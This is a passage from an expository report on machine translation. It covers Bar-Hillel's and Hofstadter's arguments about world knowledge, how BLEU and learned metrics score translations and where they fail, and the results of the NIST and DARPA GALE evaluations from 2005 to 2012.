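The chairs are a poor example for Bar-Hillel's purpose. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs can work out all the other facts from that number and a rule for comparing numbers, so a finite memory can yield an unlimited number of facts. Bar-Hillel himself wrote that people infer such facts instead of storing them, and he granted that a machine might one day infer them too.

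Bar-Hillel's remaining objection was that nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw inferences in the situations where a person would. That may well have been true in 1960. It was a good reason to expect no success in the foreseeable future, but it doesn't show that success is impossible "altogether".

### Choosing senses without an encyclopedia

Statistical translation avoided the need to store facts by learning which words tend to occur together. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, illustrate this with "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." "Duck" could translate into French as *canard*, the bird, or *se baisser*, to bend down. In their hypothetical example, a system that finds "football" nearby might give the bird a probability of 0.1 and the movement 0.9. It can then choose correctly with no stored facts about ducks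 or footballs. The same method might get Bar-Hillel's sentence right if "toy" occurs more often near mentions of playpens than of writing pens.

The method fails when the neighbouring words suggest the wrong meaning, as in an example Bar-Hillel had already given. A program that translates "pen" as *plume*, a writing pen, whenever it sees "inkstand" will be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen", which contains the same words. Counting phrases such as "in the pen" might help a little, but that phrase can also refer to a writing pen, since ink can be in one.

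Neural systems can use word order and how words relate across a whole sentence, so they have a better chance. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has collected simple sentences that they still mistranslate. In March 2023 he tried them on six systems: Google Translate, Bing Translate, Systran, DeepL, ChatGPT and Bing Chat, which he presumed ran on GPT-4 (Davis, 2023, *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*). These are some of the sentences that require everyday knowledge to translate.

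| Sentence | Choice to be made | Systems that chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working (into French) | stopped labouring, or broke down | Google Translate, DeepL, Bing Chat |
| The mechanics we called to fix the clock and the dishwasher have stopped working (into French) | the same | Bing Chat |
| The soup is hot because it contains jalapenos (into Spanish) | spicy, or high in temperature | DeepL |
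| They gave birth (into French) | feminine or masculine "they" | Systran |
| Henry sat between Marie and the stage, so *sa* view was blocked (from French) | her view, or his | none of the five tested |

The two sentences about mechanics are the most informative. Clocks and dishwashers break down, so the nearby words suggest the wrong sense of "stopped working". Bing Chat chose the right sense anyway, and also got a third version right. But it failed on the theatre sentence, which requires only a rough idea of who is sitting where.

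In the set of 20 sentences and variants, Davis counted 14 errors for Google Translate, 13 for ChatGPT and, going by his marks, 10 for Bing Chat. Each count is probably one too low, because it omits a variant that he says no system got completely right. He also warns that the collection is not a benchmark. He picked sentences because systems failed on them, targeting first Google Translate, then DeepL and then ChatGPT. The set shows that errors of this kind still occurred in 2023, but not how common they were. Davis found that the systems had improved steadily since 2016.

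Good results on such tests also need careful interpretation. Researchers intended Winograd schemas to be impossible to solve from word statistics, but *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) notes that neural networks solved them after extra training on similar material, without any particular advance in common sense. Some of the answers may also have been in the training data. A high score could therefore come from the kind of shortcut that Bar-Hillel expected to fail on the next example.

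Tests from 2025 suggest that the difficulty had shrunk but not disappeared. *DMDTEval* (2025) tested five leading open language models on ambiguous words, in four language pairs and thirteen subject areas, and found that choosing the right sense was still a challenge. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models translate better in context when they reason through intermediate steps first. It also cites a finding from the same year that reasoning models do better than standard ones on texts with complex meanings, especially long ones. Both papers are older than the leading systems of 2026, but several of those systems made the same kind of mistake with the two nurses in the *Last Translation Benchmark*.

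### Hofstadter's version

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument after Google Translate switched to neural networks. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), he tested it on French, German and Chinese and concluded that it processed text without understanding anything.

Hofstadter's first example describes a couple who own two of everything: "There's his car and her car, his towels and her towels". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so "his car" and "her car" are both *sa voiture*. Google Translate produced "il y a sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the contrast. Hofstadter's version keeps it by adding *à elle* ("hers") and *à lui* ("his"). When he had the program translate that version back into English, it produced "his own car and his own car".

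He explained these errors by the program's ignorance of couples, houses and possessions. That could explain the first error, since a translator has to see the point of the sentence before adding words to make it clear. It is a poor explanation of the second, because the French specifies whose car is whose, and anyone who knows the grammar can translate *à elle* without knowing anything about couples. It is also a poor explanation of his German example, in which the program translated *Wissenschaftlerinnen*, female scholars, as plain "scientists", even though the word's ending shows that they are women.

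When a friend suggested that vastly bigger databases would fix the errors, Hofstadter replied that "even much bigger ones" would not, because the program had no ideas. He didn't rule out that machines could in principle understand meaning. He thought they would translate jokes, novels and poems well once they had ideas, emotions and experiences as people do, but he believed this was "extremely far away". He gave no date, but said he would concede if a translation engine wrote a witty novel in rhyming English verse.

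*Making AI meaningful again* (2019) uses his sentences to support a claim closer to Bar-Hillel's. It argues that nobody could list all the contexts that affect meaning and label them in the training data. That is probably true, but developers train language models mostly on unlabelled text, so they don't need such a list.

In reply to Hofstadter, the China scholar Victor Mair agreed that the Chinese translation was bad. But Mair (2018), in *Don't blame Google Translate*, argued that nobody sensible expects a machine to match a skilled translator, and that the program's purpose is to give readers the gist. A doctoral student in language processing objected in the comments that researchers were trying to represent context and whole sentences, and that Hofstadter's explanations of particular errors were guesses. Another commenter defended one of the "errors", Google's use of "odd" for *Ungeraden*,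 a mathematician's word for people whom nationalist professors wanted to keep out. Hofstadter had translated the word as "undesirables", but the commenter took it as a pun on odd numbers, which "odd" comes closer to preserving.

Mair also ran the closest thing to a retest, putting the same Chinese passage through Google Translate a few days after the essay appeared. The program now gave the main character's name correctly the first time, but later called him "Zhong book", and it still described him as a graduate student when he was supervising graduate students. There seems to be no published retest on the systems of 2026.

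Hofstadter's view of the technology has changed, though. Hofstadter (2026), in *Why Learning a Language Still Matters*, grants that AI can "impressively help anyone to write and read in almost any language", and describes getting emails in flawless English from Chinese readers who had used it. He still dislikes machine translation because it allows only a surface-level exchange of ideas and spares people the effort of learning a language. This objection would apply even if the translations were perfect. He doesn't say that machines now understand what they translate, but he no longer cites bad translations as evidence that they don't.

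### Which premise failed

Bar-Hillel's argument failed in its premise that nobody can give a machine the knowledge it needs. He imagined people writing the facts down one by one, and he was probably right that this was hopeless. Developers instead trained networks on very large amounts of text, and the networks learned enough regularities to choose the right sense in many cases where neighbouring words suggest the wrong one. His remark about learning machines was therefore a better guide to later developments than his discussion of an encyclopedia. His forecast was about the quality of the output, so it doesn't matter here whether this counts as knowing how big a playpen is.

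His last step also has a problem. He argued that a machine that sometimes chooses wrongly cannot match a qualified translator without a post-editor. But he had also said that translators make mistakes and that he was "comparing averages only". By that standard, a machine can mistranslate an occasional sentence and still do as well as a human overall, as the best systems did for most language pairs at WMT in 2025.

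A weaker version of Bar-Hillel's claim still holds, because unaided systems make some mistakes that a careful reader would avoid. His warning about smooth output also applies more strongly to them than it did to the systems of 1960. When a system writes "his view" for a French phrase with *sa* that means "her view", the English still reads well, and a reader who knows no French cannot spot the mistake. This is a reason to have someone check a translation when a mistake could have serious consequences, as people often do with human translations. To show that machines need more checking than humans do, someone would have to count such errors in ordinary documents translated by both, which neither Davis nor Hofstadter tried to do.

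## How BLEU scores a translation

Having people mark errors is slow, and a research team may want to compare two versions of its system every day. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", a formula that a computer can apply in seconds. It is based on the word sequences that a translation shares with its reference translations. Researchers soon reported most of their progress in BLEU scores, so many later judgements of how close machines were to human quality depend on what those scores mean.

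### The formula

BLEU starts with precision, the share of the output's word sequences of a given length that also occur in a reference. It clips the counts, so a sequence counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, the output "the the the the" has a one-word precision of 2/4 instead of 4/4. BLEU calculates clipped precision for sequences of one, two, three and four words and takes the geometric mean of the four results, which is the fourth root of their product.

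Precision alone would favour systems that print only the few words they are surest of. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty (BP) for output shorter than the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here p₁ to p₄ are the clipped precisions, c is the number of words in the output, and r is the number in the reference. If there are several references, r is the length of the one closest in length to the output. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) called the brevity penalty a stop-gap. A direct measure of what the output leaves out would be better, but it is hard to define when several references word things differently.

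A BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, but researchers often multiply it by 100 and report it in points. They add up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, so a published score usually covers hundreds or thousands of sentences.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference is "Yesterday the committee rejected the plan after long debate". One system outputs "the committee approved the plan after long debate", and another outputs "The plan was turned down by the committee yesterday". With capitalization ignored, the two translations score as follows.

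| | "approved" | "turned down" |
|---|---|---|
| One-word matches | 7/8 | 5/9 |
| Two-word matches | 5/7 | 2/8 |
| Three-word matches | 3/6 | 0/7 |
| Four-word matches | 2/5 | 0/6 |
| Brevity penalty | exp(1 − 9/8) = 0.88 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.52 | 0 |

The "approved" version reverses the meaning and still scores 0.52. It would have scored the same with "dismissed", a good translation, because the formula treats every unmatched word alike. The "turned down" version leaves out the debate but gets the decision right. It scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and one zero makes the whole product zero.

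Programs usually avoid such zeros by smoothing, which replaces them with small fractions. The default method in sacreBLEU, a standard program for calculating BLEU, counts the first zero as half a match and the next as a quarter. That would raise the second sentence's score to 0.14, still far below the first sentence's.

Without the brevity penalty, the fragment "the plan after long debate" would score 1, because it has perfect precision at every length. With the penalty, it still scores 0.45, although it doesn't say what happened to the plan.

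BLEU is a harsh test when it scores a single sentence against a single reference. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out that it was meant for large documents and several references, though researchers often use it on single sentences with only one. Over thousands of sentences, the effects of wording that happens to differ from the reference tend to average out, provided that they affect all the systems about equally.

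### IBM's test against human raters

Papineni and his colleagues tried the formula on five English translations of about 500 sentences from 40 Chinese news stories, scoring each against two professional reference translations. The three from commercial systems scored 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09. A human translator who was a native speaker of neither language scored 0.19, and a native English speaker scored 0.26.

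Two groups of ten people, none of them professional translators, then rated all five versions of 50 sentences from 1 to 5. The first group were native English speakers, who judged only how well the English read. The second were native Chinese speakers living in the United States. The correlation between BLEU and the average ratings was 0.99 for the first group and 0.96 for the second, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

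Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because each rests on five points and the two human translators scored at least twice as high as the best machine. Almost any measure that scores decent human work far above poor machine output will produce a high correlation on such data. The test did show that BLEU could distinguish human translations from those of 2002's machines, but it gave much less evidence of how BLEU would behave once machine translations were nearly as good as human ones.

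### Why a score is not a percentage of human quality

The native English speaker scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 when the IBM researchers used four, because more references give an output more chances to match. The 0.26 therefore doesn't mean that the translation was a quarter as good as a professional's.

Adding a second reference can greatly change a single sentence's score. If the committee example also had the reference "Yesterday the plan was turned down by the committee after long debate", the score of the "turned down" version would rise from 0 to 0.89, while the "approved" version would stay at 0.52.

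The score also depends on how the program splits text into words. If the first reference and the "approved" output both end in a full stop, a program that leaves it attached to "debate" still gives 0.52. One that counts it as a separate word gives 0.59, because the full stop adds a match at every length. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) describes sacreBLEU as a response to this problem, because BLEU varied so much with settings that researchers needed a common version. The problem is greater for languages such as Chinese and Japanese, which put no spaces between words. sacreBLEU has separate word-splitting methods for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and scores from different methods are not comparable.

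Even with fixed settings, BLEU scores are lower for some languages than for others. A Finnish noun has many endings, and one wrong ending loses a match that an English noun would have kept. A system that scores 40 points translating into English and 25 into Finnish may therefore be equally close to human quality in both, or closer in Finnish. Scores also depend on the kind of text. A translator has much more choice of wording in a short story than in a weather bulletin, so two good translations of the story will share fewer word sequences.

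BLEU scores are comparable only when they come from fairly similar systems translating the same test set and are computed with the same references and settings.

### How human work can score below a machine's

A human translator can move a phrase to the front, choose a less common verb or make a passive sentence active. Each choice may improve the translation but reduce its matches with the reference translations. A statistical system learns the most common translations from texts that may closely resemble the test texts, and its engineers may also have adjusted it to raise its BLEU score.

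Callison-Burch and colleagues examined seven Arabic-to-English entries from the 2005 round of the yearly translation tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Two judges had scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy, using a reference translation instead of the Arabic text. The entry they ranked first was not fully automatic, because English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result.

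In one sentence, for example, the human-aided entry lost credit because its wording differed from the reference. In the reference, Iran's foreign minister Kharazi "would boycott" a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The human-aided entry used "will not attend" and "interfering", which didn't match, though the judges gave it 5 and 4 for adequacy. A fully automatic system's translation left out that Kharazi was staying away, and the judges gave it 3 and 2. Yet it matched 27 single words, against 24 for the human-aided version, and the two had the same number of three-word matches. The human-aided version was ahead only on four-word sequences, by 12 to 10.

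For all seven entries, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in adequacy scores (R² = 0.14) and almost none of the variation in fluency. Without the human-aided entry, the figures rose to 87% and 74%. The other six were statistical systems trained on the same paired texts, and engineers had tuned most of them to maximise BLEU. So BLEU worked well for ranking similar systems but badly for an entry made in a different way, though one unusual entry out of seven is not much evidence by itself.

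Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore ran their own test, comparing Systran, the rule-based system, with two statistical systems for translating European Parliament proceedings from French to English. They trained one statistical system on 14 to 15 million words in each language. They chose the other, trained on a sixty-fourth of that material, because its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. They calculated BLEU scores on 2,000 sentences, and three judges rated 300 sentences from each system. By those ratings, BLEU greatly underestimated Systran.

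The statistical systems had an advantage because they had trained on other parts of the same proceedings and could pick up the parliament's habitual phrases. This is a reason to distrust the BLEU comparison, since a reader might not care whether a translation used those phrases.

Callison-Burch and colleagues also objected to BLEU on theoretical grounds. The formula does not measure how the matching pieces fit together, so an evaluator can cut a sentence wherever a two-word sequence doesn't match and shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. An 18-word sentence from the 2005 test allowed at least 40,320 such versions, most of them nonsense. Replacing unmatched words with any other words doesn't lower the score either. This is less worrying in practice because real systems don't shuffle their output at random, but it explains how a system can gain BLEU points without its translations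 reading any better.

### What a gain of one or two points means

Mathur and colleagues examined the systems at WMT in 2019, most of which were neural. For most language pairs, raters had scored each translation from 0 to 100, typically giving 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system. Across language pairs, the researchers could compare the difference in BLEU with the difference in human ratings for 1,362 pairs of systems.

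Researchers at the time often published gains of one or two BLEU points. Mathur and colleagues found that when two systems differed by this much, people judged the higher-scoring one to be better about half the time. Even when the gap was three to five points, raters found no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs of systems. When two systems' scores were too close for a statistical test to separate, people still preferred one of them in half the cases.

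Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real improvements hidden by noise in the ratings. That noise doesn't explain the opposite error, where raters saw a difference that BLEU missed. Other formulas made fewer errors than BLEU. One was chrF, which counts sequences of characters and so gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending. But over half of each formula's errors were common to all five formulas compared.

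The organisers of the 2019 evaluation had raised the more alarming possibility that automatic scores become unreliable for the best systems. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation with human ratings fell as they removed the weaker systems, and it was near zero or negative when only four were left. If this were true in general, BLEU would be least useful for judging claims of human quality, which are made about the best systems.

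Mathur and colleagues doubted that the data could show that BLEU fails on strong systems in particular. They looked at groups of four systems at every level of quality and found the correlation unstable throughout. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups shared three systems. Four systems of nearly equal quality are too few for a correlation to mean much. The evidence from 2019 therefore shows that BLEU is unreliable for small differences in quality, but not that it is especially unreliable for strong systems.

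One or two very bad systems can inflate the correlations that people cited in BLEU's favour, because any formula that gives those systems low scores can look accurate. For English to Kazakh, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.85 with all 11 systems and 0.58 without two outliers. IBM's original test had the same weakness, but its outliers were good human translations.

### The case for BLEU

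These results count against using BLEU to decide whether a machine translates as well as a person. They count much less against using it to tune systems, which is what engineers mostly did with it. A statistical system has settings that balance, for example, the fluency of the output against its closeness to the source. Finding good values means scoring translations of the same texts again and again, which would be too expensive with human raters. BLEU also gives the same output the same score every time, as long as BLEU's own settings stay fixed, whereas a new group of raters may disagree with the last.

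Callison-Burch and colleagues accepted this defence. They recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to one system, for comparing systems built on similar principles and for tuning, until a better metric appeared. Their figure of 87% for the six similar NIST entries supports using BLEU to compare similar systems. They advised against using it to compare very different systems or to look for rare improvements.

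By 2020, Mathur and colleagues wanted researchers to stop using BLEU, because better formulas existed and cost little more to run. They also wanted researchers to confirm small gains with human ratings. In 2022, the WMT evaluation of such formulas advised researchers to move beyond word overlap, but *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese and English translation, describes BLEU as still widely used.

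### Learned metrics

The main replacements for BLEU are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. COMET is the best known. In COMET, as *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains, a multilingual network converts the source, the output and the reference into three lists of numbers that represent their content. A second, smaller network predicts a score from these lists. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "turned down" can earn credit where the reference has "rejected".

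The 2022 version was trained mostly on human ratings from WMT from 2017 to 2019. A related metric, CometKiwi, uses only the source and the output, without a reference. Google's MetricX began as a similar idea, and its 2025 version adapts Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model. Other evaluators skip the special training and ask a large language model to judge the translation.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) compared 48 automatic evaluators with human ratings in 16 language pairs. The strongest language-model judges were best at deciding which of two systems was better overall. But they were worse at scoring individual passages than chrF and two older measures that compare word meanings without training on human ratings. These older measures also beat the trained metrics, which had won in recent years. The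 organisers called this surprising and could not fully explain it. The texts were longer and harder than before, and the languages more varied, so they may have differed too much from the trained metrics' training data.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, cites the organisers' findings for 2026, which are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Good automatic evaluation apparently no longer requires the largest commercial models.

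### Known faults of the learned metrics

In 2025, researchers submitted sets of difficult cases to WMT to find where automatic evaluators fail. Lavie and colleagues report that some evaluators gave good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. Others had a consistent gender bias, gave unstable scores to very poor translations, or agreed poorly with human judgments on low-resource languages. Like BLEU, COMET has a problem with splitting words. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (2026) traces a bias in its scores for Indian languages to how it divides different scripts into pieces.

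Informal writing is another weak point. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) tested translations of social-media posts with xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors. In 29% of cases, xCOMET gave a high score to a translation that people had rated poor. Its average score was about 31% higher for severe cultural errors than for milder ones. The paper attributes this to literal translations, which can look faithful word by word but miss what the writer meant.

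Automatic metrics can also give a translation a lower score when it is adapted to its readers. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), translation systems received instructions about the audience and purpose of each text. A language-model judge then scored their output higher, but xCOMET and a variant of chrF scored it lower in all five languages. The judge and xCOMET disagreed in 21% to 50% of cases for conversation and social media, and in only about 10% for more formal text. The disagreement alone doesn't show which was wrong, but the researchers read examples and found better, more informal translations with lower xCOMET scores. Their reference translations were rather formal, which may have lowered those scores further.

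Learned metrics can also give wrong scores when the reference is wrong. Kim and colleagues kept each machine translation the same and damaged its reference in one of seven ways. When they replaced the reference with a translation into a third language, the score rose for 12% of passages with xCOMET and 14% with MetricX-24. These increases may not be entirely a fault, since a multilingual network can still get the meaning of an English sentence from a German one. But replacing the reference also changed the order of three or four of the 36 pairs among nine systems.

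They consider changed names the worst problem, because xCOMET gave higher scores with the wrong names in 27% of passages, and MetricX-24 did so in 23%. This experiment is hard to trust because chrF scores rose by 43 points on average, and swapping a few names could not create that much overlap. The language model that made the swaps probably reworded the rest of the reference too, which could also have raised the learned metrics' scores.

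The last fault is that developers can optimise for a metric once they trust it. They can have a system produce many candidate translations and output the one that the metric scores highest. This raises the score whether or not a reader would notice an improvement, much as tuning statistical systems to BLEU could. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems built this way. The WMT organisers gave participants that ranking as a provisional result and based the official one on human evaluation.

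## Statistical translation in the NIST evaluations, 2001 to 2012

For about a decade, NIST used BLEU to score research systems that translated Arabic and Chinese into English. Nearly all the leading systems were statistical, so the results are a good record of what statistical translation achieved before neural networks replaced it.

### How a statistical system chooses its output

Given a foreign sentence f, a statistical system looks for the English sentence e that is most probably its translation. By Bayes' rule, this is the e with the largest value of

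P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the language model, an estimate of how likely e is as a piece of English. P(f | e) is the translation model, an estimate of how likely f is as a translation of e. Engineers can estimate P(e) from English text alone, which is far more plentiful than translated text.

A simple language model scores a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the two words before it. The Spanish *la casa verde* translates word for word as "the house green". A translation model that only matches words may rate "the house green" and "the green house" equally, but the language model gives the second a much higher probability.

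The translation model learns from paired texts, which Och (2005), in *The machines do the translating*, calls parallel text. Nobody has marked which words correspond. IBM's word-based method starts by treating all possible matches within a sentence pair as equally likely, then improves its estimates in rounds. Suppose the only training text is *la casa* / "the house" and *la flor* / "the flower". Because *la* occurs alongside "the" twice, the first round gives it a probability of 0.5 as the counterpart of "the", against 0.25 each for *casa* and *flor*. The second round raises the probability for *la* to 0.6 and puts *casa* ahead of *la* as the counterpart of "house", by 0.57 to 0.43. Further rounds bring the probabilities of both matches closer to 1.

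Word-based systems do badly on expressions such as *tener en cuenta*, which means "take into account" but is literally "have in account". Phrase-based systems, which became standard during the NIST years, store sequences of words with their translations, and a "phrase" can be any sequence, grammatical or not. Storing *casa verde* with "green house" also gives the right word order without help from the language model.

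The last component is the search. If a sentence has ten words with five possible translations each, and the words can go in any order, there are about 35 trillion possible outputs. The program therefore builds its translation from left to right and keeps only the most promising beginnings, so it may discard the beginning of the best translation. It also considers only a few neighbouring words at a time, which makes it weak at moving words a long way.

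A new team could assemble a statistical system quickly. *Stanford University's Chinese-to-English Statistical Machine Translation System for the 2008 NIST Evaluation* (Galley, Finkel and Manning, 2008) describes how the team spent three weeks scaling up a phrase-based system to use nearly all the permitted Chinese-English text. The system came eighth of 20 in its track.

### How NIST ran the tests

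NIST held a trial evaluation on Chinese news in December 2001. Lavie, Vogel and colleagues (2002) noted in *DARPA TIDES MT Group Meeting* that human translations scored higher than machine translations on the automatic measures. NIST (2002) then planned that year's evaluation as the first of a series.

In each evaluation, NIST sent texts to the participants, who translated them with their own systems and returned the translations for scoring. The 2005 test used 100 news agency articles in each language, with four reference translations of each article (NIST, 2005). Twenty groups from universities, companies and government laboratories took part, and 40 organisations took part in 2006.

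The evaluations had two main tracks. In the restricted track, teams could train only on text from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers. In the open track, they could use any publicly available text that existed before a cut-off date. The two tracks let NIST partly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of better data.

The table gives the best BLEU score in each track, out of 100. It starts in 2005 because official scores for individual systems from earlier years don't seem to be public. USC-ISI is the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, and BBN and SAIC are American defence contractors.

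| Year and test texts | Arabic, restricted | Arabic, open | Chinese, restricted | Chinese, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: newswire | 51.3 (Google) | 51.4 (Google) | 35.3 (Google) | 35.2 (Google) |
| 2006: newswire, newsgroups, broadcast news | 42.8 (Google) | 45.4 (Google) | 33.9 (USC-ISI) | 35.0 (Google) |
| 2008: newswire, web forums | 45.6 (Google) | 47.7 (Google) | 30.9 (Microsoft and partners) | 32.0 (Google) |
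| 2009: new newswire and web text for Arabic, reused 2008 texts for Chinese | 48.3 (Cambridge) | 49.8 (IBM) | 32.3 (USC-ISI) | none |
| 2012: reused 2008 texts for Arabic, new newswire and web text for Chinese | 49.5 (BBN) | none | 31.0 (BBN) | 22.5 (SAIC) |

The 2006 scores come from the part of the test with four reference translations. For 2009 and 2012, the table leaves out entries that combined the output of several systems.

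### Google's 2005 entry

In the 2005 evaluation, Google came first in both tracks for Arabic and Chinese. In the restricted track, it led USC-ISI by 4.7 BLEU points for Arabic and 4.6 for Chinese. Systran's rule-based system scored only 10.8 for Arabic and 14.7 for Chinese, though BLEU tends to underrate rule-based translation.

Google won by nearly five points in the track where everyone had the same text to choose from, and it did no better in the open track. These official scores are evidence against crediting the win to Google's access to the web. Google must have made better use of the shared data, perhaps with better methods or more computing power, but NIST's results don't show how. Extra text did help Google later, when its open entry beat its restricted one by 2.5 points in Arabic and 1.8 in Chinese in 2006, and by about two points in each language in 2008.

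### Which scores are comparable

The Arabic scores in the table fell sharply in 2006 and had not recovered by 2012, probably because the test got harder. The 2005 texts were all newswire, and NIST (2006) added newsgroup posts and broadcast transcripts. Google's restricted Arabic system scored 48.1 on newswire in 2006 but 32.3 on newsgroups. On newswire alone, the best restricted Arabic scores in the four evaluations from 2005 to 2009 were 51.3, 48.1, 51.6 and 56.7, which looks more like progress, but the articles were different each time.

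Scores also depend on the number of reference translations. Part of the 2006 test had one reference instead of four, and Google's restricted score for Arabic newswire on that part was 26.5.

NIST also changed the formula's brevity penalty. In 2008 it calculated the penalty from the shortest reference translation, and from 2009 it used the one closest in length to the output. NIST (2008) published scores by both methods for Arabic. The choice of method affected Google's lead over a joint entry from IBM and the University of Maryland, which was 0.3 points with the shortest reference and 2.3 with the closest.

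Another problem with the 2009 Arabic scores is that teams in GALE, a US military research programme, had already had access to the test data. NIST (2009) warned of this and reported their results separately. Cambridge and IBM appear to be in that group. The best score in the other group was 47.7, for a joint entry by the University of Le Mans and Systran, so the advantage of earlier access was probably small.

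To allow comparison between years, NIST gave teams a second set of texts, the progress test, in 2008 and used it again in 2009 and 2012. Teams had to delete the texts and their translations after submission. NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012) gives returning teams' scores for all three years, calculated with the same version of BLEU. These scores are the right ones for measuring progress. All those below are from the restricted track.

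| | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, BBN | 41.9* | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| Arabic, USC-ISI | 40.3* | 43.0 | 45.5 |
| Arabic, Le Mans | 41.1 | none | 46.4 |
| Chinese, BBN | 30.6* | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| Chinese, USC-ISI | 29.9* | 32.3 | 31.9 |
| Chinese, National Research Council Canada | 24.8 | 28.1 | 33.7 |

An asterisk marks an entry that combined several systems. Combining can raise scores a lot. In an informal 2009 exercise, BBN scored 57.5 by merging other teams' Arabic translations, while the best single system scored 50.1 on the same texts. The gains of BBN and USC-ISI since 2008 may therefore be understated.

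### Pace, and the gap between Arabic and Chinese

BBN's Arabic score rose almost eight points in four years, or about two a year, with no sign of slowing. The best Chinese score in the table rose only about three points, from 30.6 to 33.7, with about half of that gain coming by 2009 and the rest by 2012.

This is weak evidence that Chinese scores were reaching a ceiling. The Canadian team gained nine points over the same period and overtook the earlier leaders. BBN's small gain after 2009 also combines a rise in its Chinese newswire score, from 34.8 to 38.7, with a fall in its web text score, from 27.0 to 24.4. Google, which had led most of the earlier tables, does not appear in the 2009 or 2012 results, so the best published score may not have been the best achievable.

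Some of the gains also come from weaker teams catching up. The University of Amsterdam's Arabic score rose from 28.2 in 2009 to 46.4 in 2012, the largest gain in the series. The university had sent NIST a late or corrected system for another Arabic test in 2009, so the low starting score may partly reflect a bug.

Systems scored far higher on Arabic than on Chinese throughout, by 16 points in the restricted track in 2005 and again on the progress test in 2012. But the two languages had different texts and reference translations. A smaller part of the 2012 evaluation allows a fairer comparison because it seems to have used the same 143 documents in five source languages. In the version with the higher scores, the best system scored 41.3 from Arabic and 31.6 from Chinese. This gap of about ten points suggests that Chinese was harder for these systems, but that the headline scores exaggerated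 the difference.

The same documents show that progress was narrow. The best scores were 26.7 from Farsi, 23.7 from Dari and 11.2 from Korean, though far fewer teams entered for those languages. Even from Chinese, the best system scored 31.0 on the new newswire and web texts but only 21.4 on a kind of text that NIST had not used before.

### GALE and its accuracy targets

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted a measure of how much work a translation still needs, which BLEU does not directly indicate. From 2006 to 2011, DARPA funded GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), a program to turn Arabic and Chinese text and speech into English that soldiers and analysts could use. BBN, IBM and the research institute SRI led the three competing teams.

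GALE measured translation by human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. An editor makes as few changes as possible until the output has the same meaning as a careful human translation and is just as easy to understand. An evaluator then calculates

HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected text

An edit is an added, deleted or replaced word, or a group of words moved to another place. DARPA subtracted HTER from 100% and reported the result as accuracy, so an HTER of 25% meant 75% accuracy. Przybocki (2006) explains that DARPA chose the measure after background studies of how many edits a translation could need and still be directly usable by military personnel.

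HTER corrects one of BLEU's main faults, because a good translation in unexpected words needs no edits. "The plan was turned down by the committee yesterday" scored 0 by BLEU, but an editor would only have to add "after long debate". That is three edits in a corrected text of twelve words, for an HTER of 25%. "The committee approved the plan after long debate" reverses the meaning, but changing "approved" to "rejected" and adding "yesterday" takes only two edits in nine words, or 22%. Because HTER counts all edits equally, it still rates the translation with the dangerous mistake slightly better than the one that only leaves out a phrase.

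DARPA's first-year targets were 75% accuracy for text and 65% for speech. Tom's Hardware's *DARPA funds automatic language translation project* reported a final goal of 90 to 95% by 2010. AFCEA, an association for military communications, described the goal as 85 to 95% accuracy in 90 to 95% of documents. AFCEA's version is stricter in one way, since an average can be high even when some documents are translated very badly. Olive (2006), the programme's manager, also presented minimum targets for the years in between.

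The teams took the first test in June 2006. BBN's team reached 75.3% for Arabic text, 75.2% for Chinese text and 69.4% for Arabic speech, according to the Southeast Missourian's *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator*. DARPA had planned to drop teams that fell short, but The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation* reports that the agency kept all three and tightened the requirements.

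BBN also met its second-year targets for newswire and broadcast news, according to *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*, a Speech Technology item based on a company announcement. In the third phase, the best team met its Chinese target for web text but narrowly missed those for newswire, broadcast news and broadcast conversation. There seems to be no published result in which a team reached 90 to 95% in both languages by 2010.

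The final goal was unusually easy to check as a forecast because it specified the languages, the year and the measure. However, officials may have set it to push the teams rather than because they thought it likely to be met. Missing it shows that progress was slower than DARPA wanted, and perhaps slower than it expected.

### How usable the best output was

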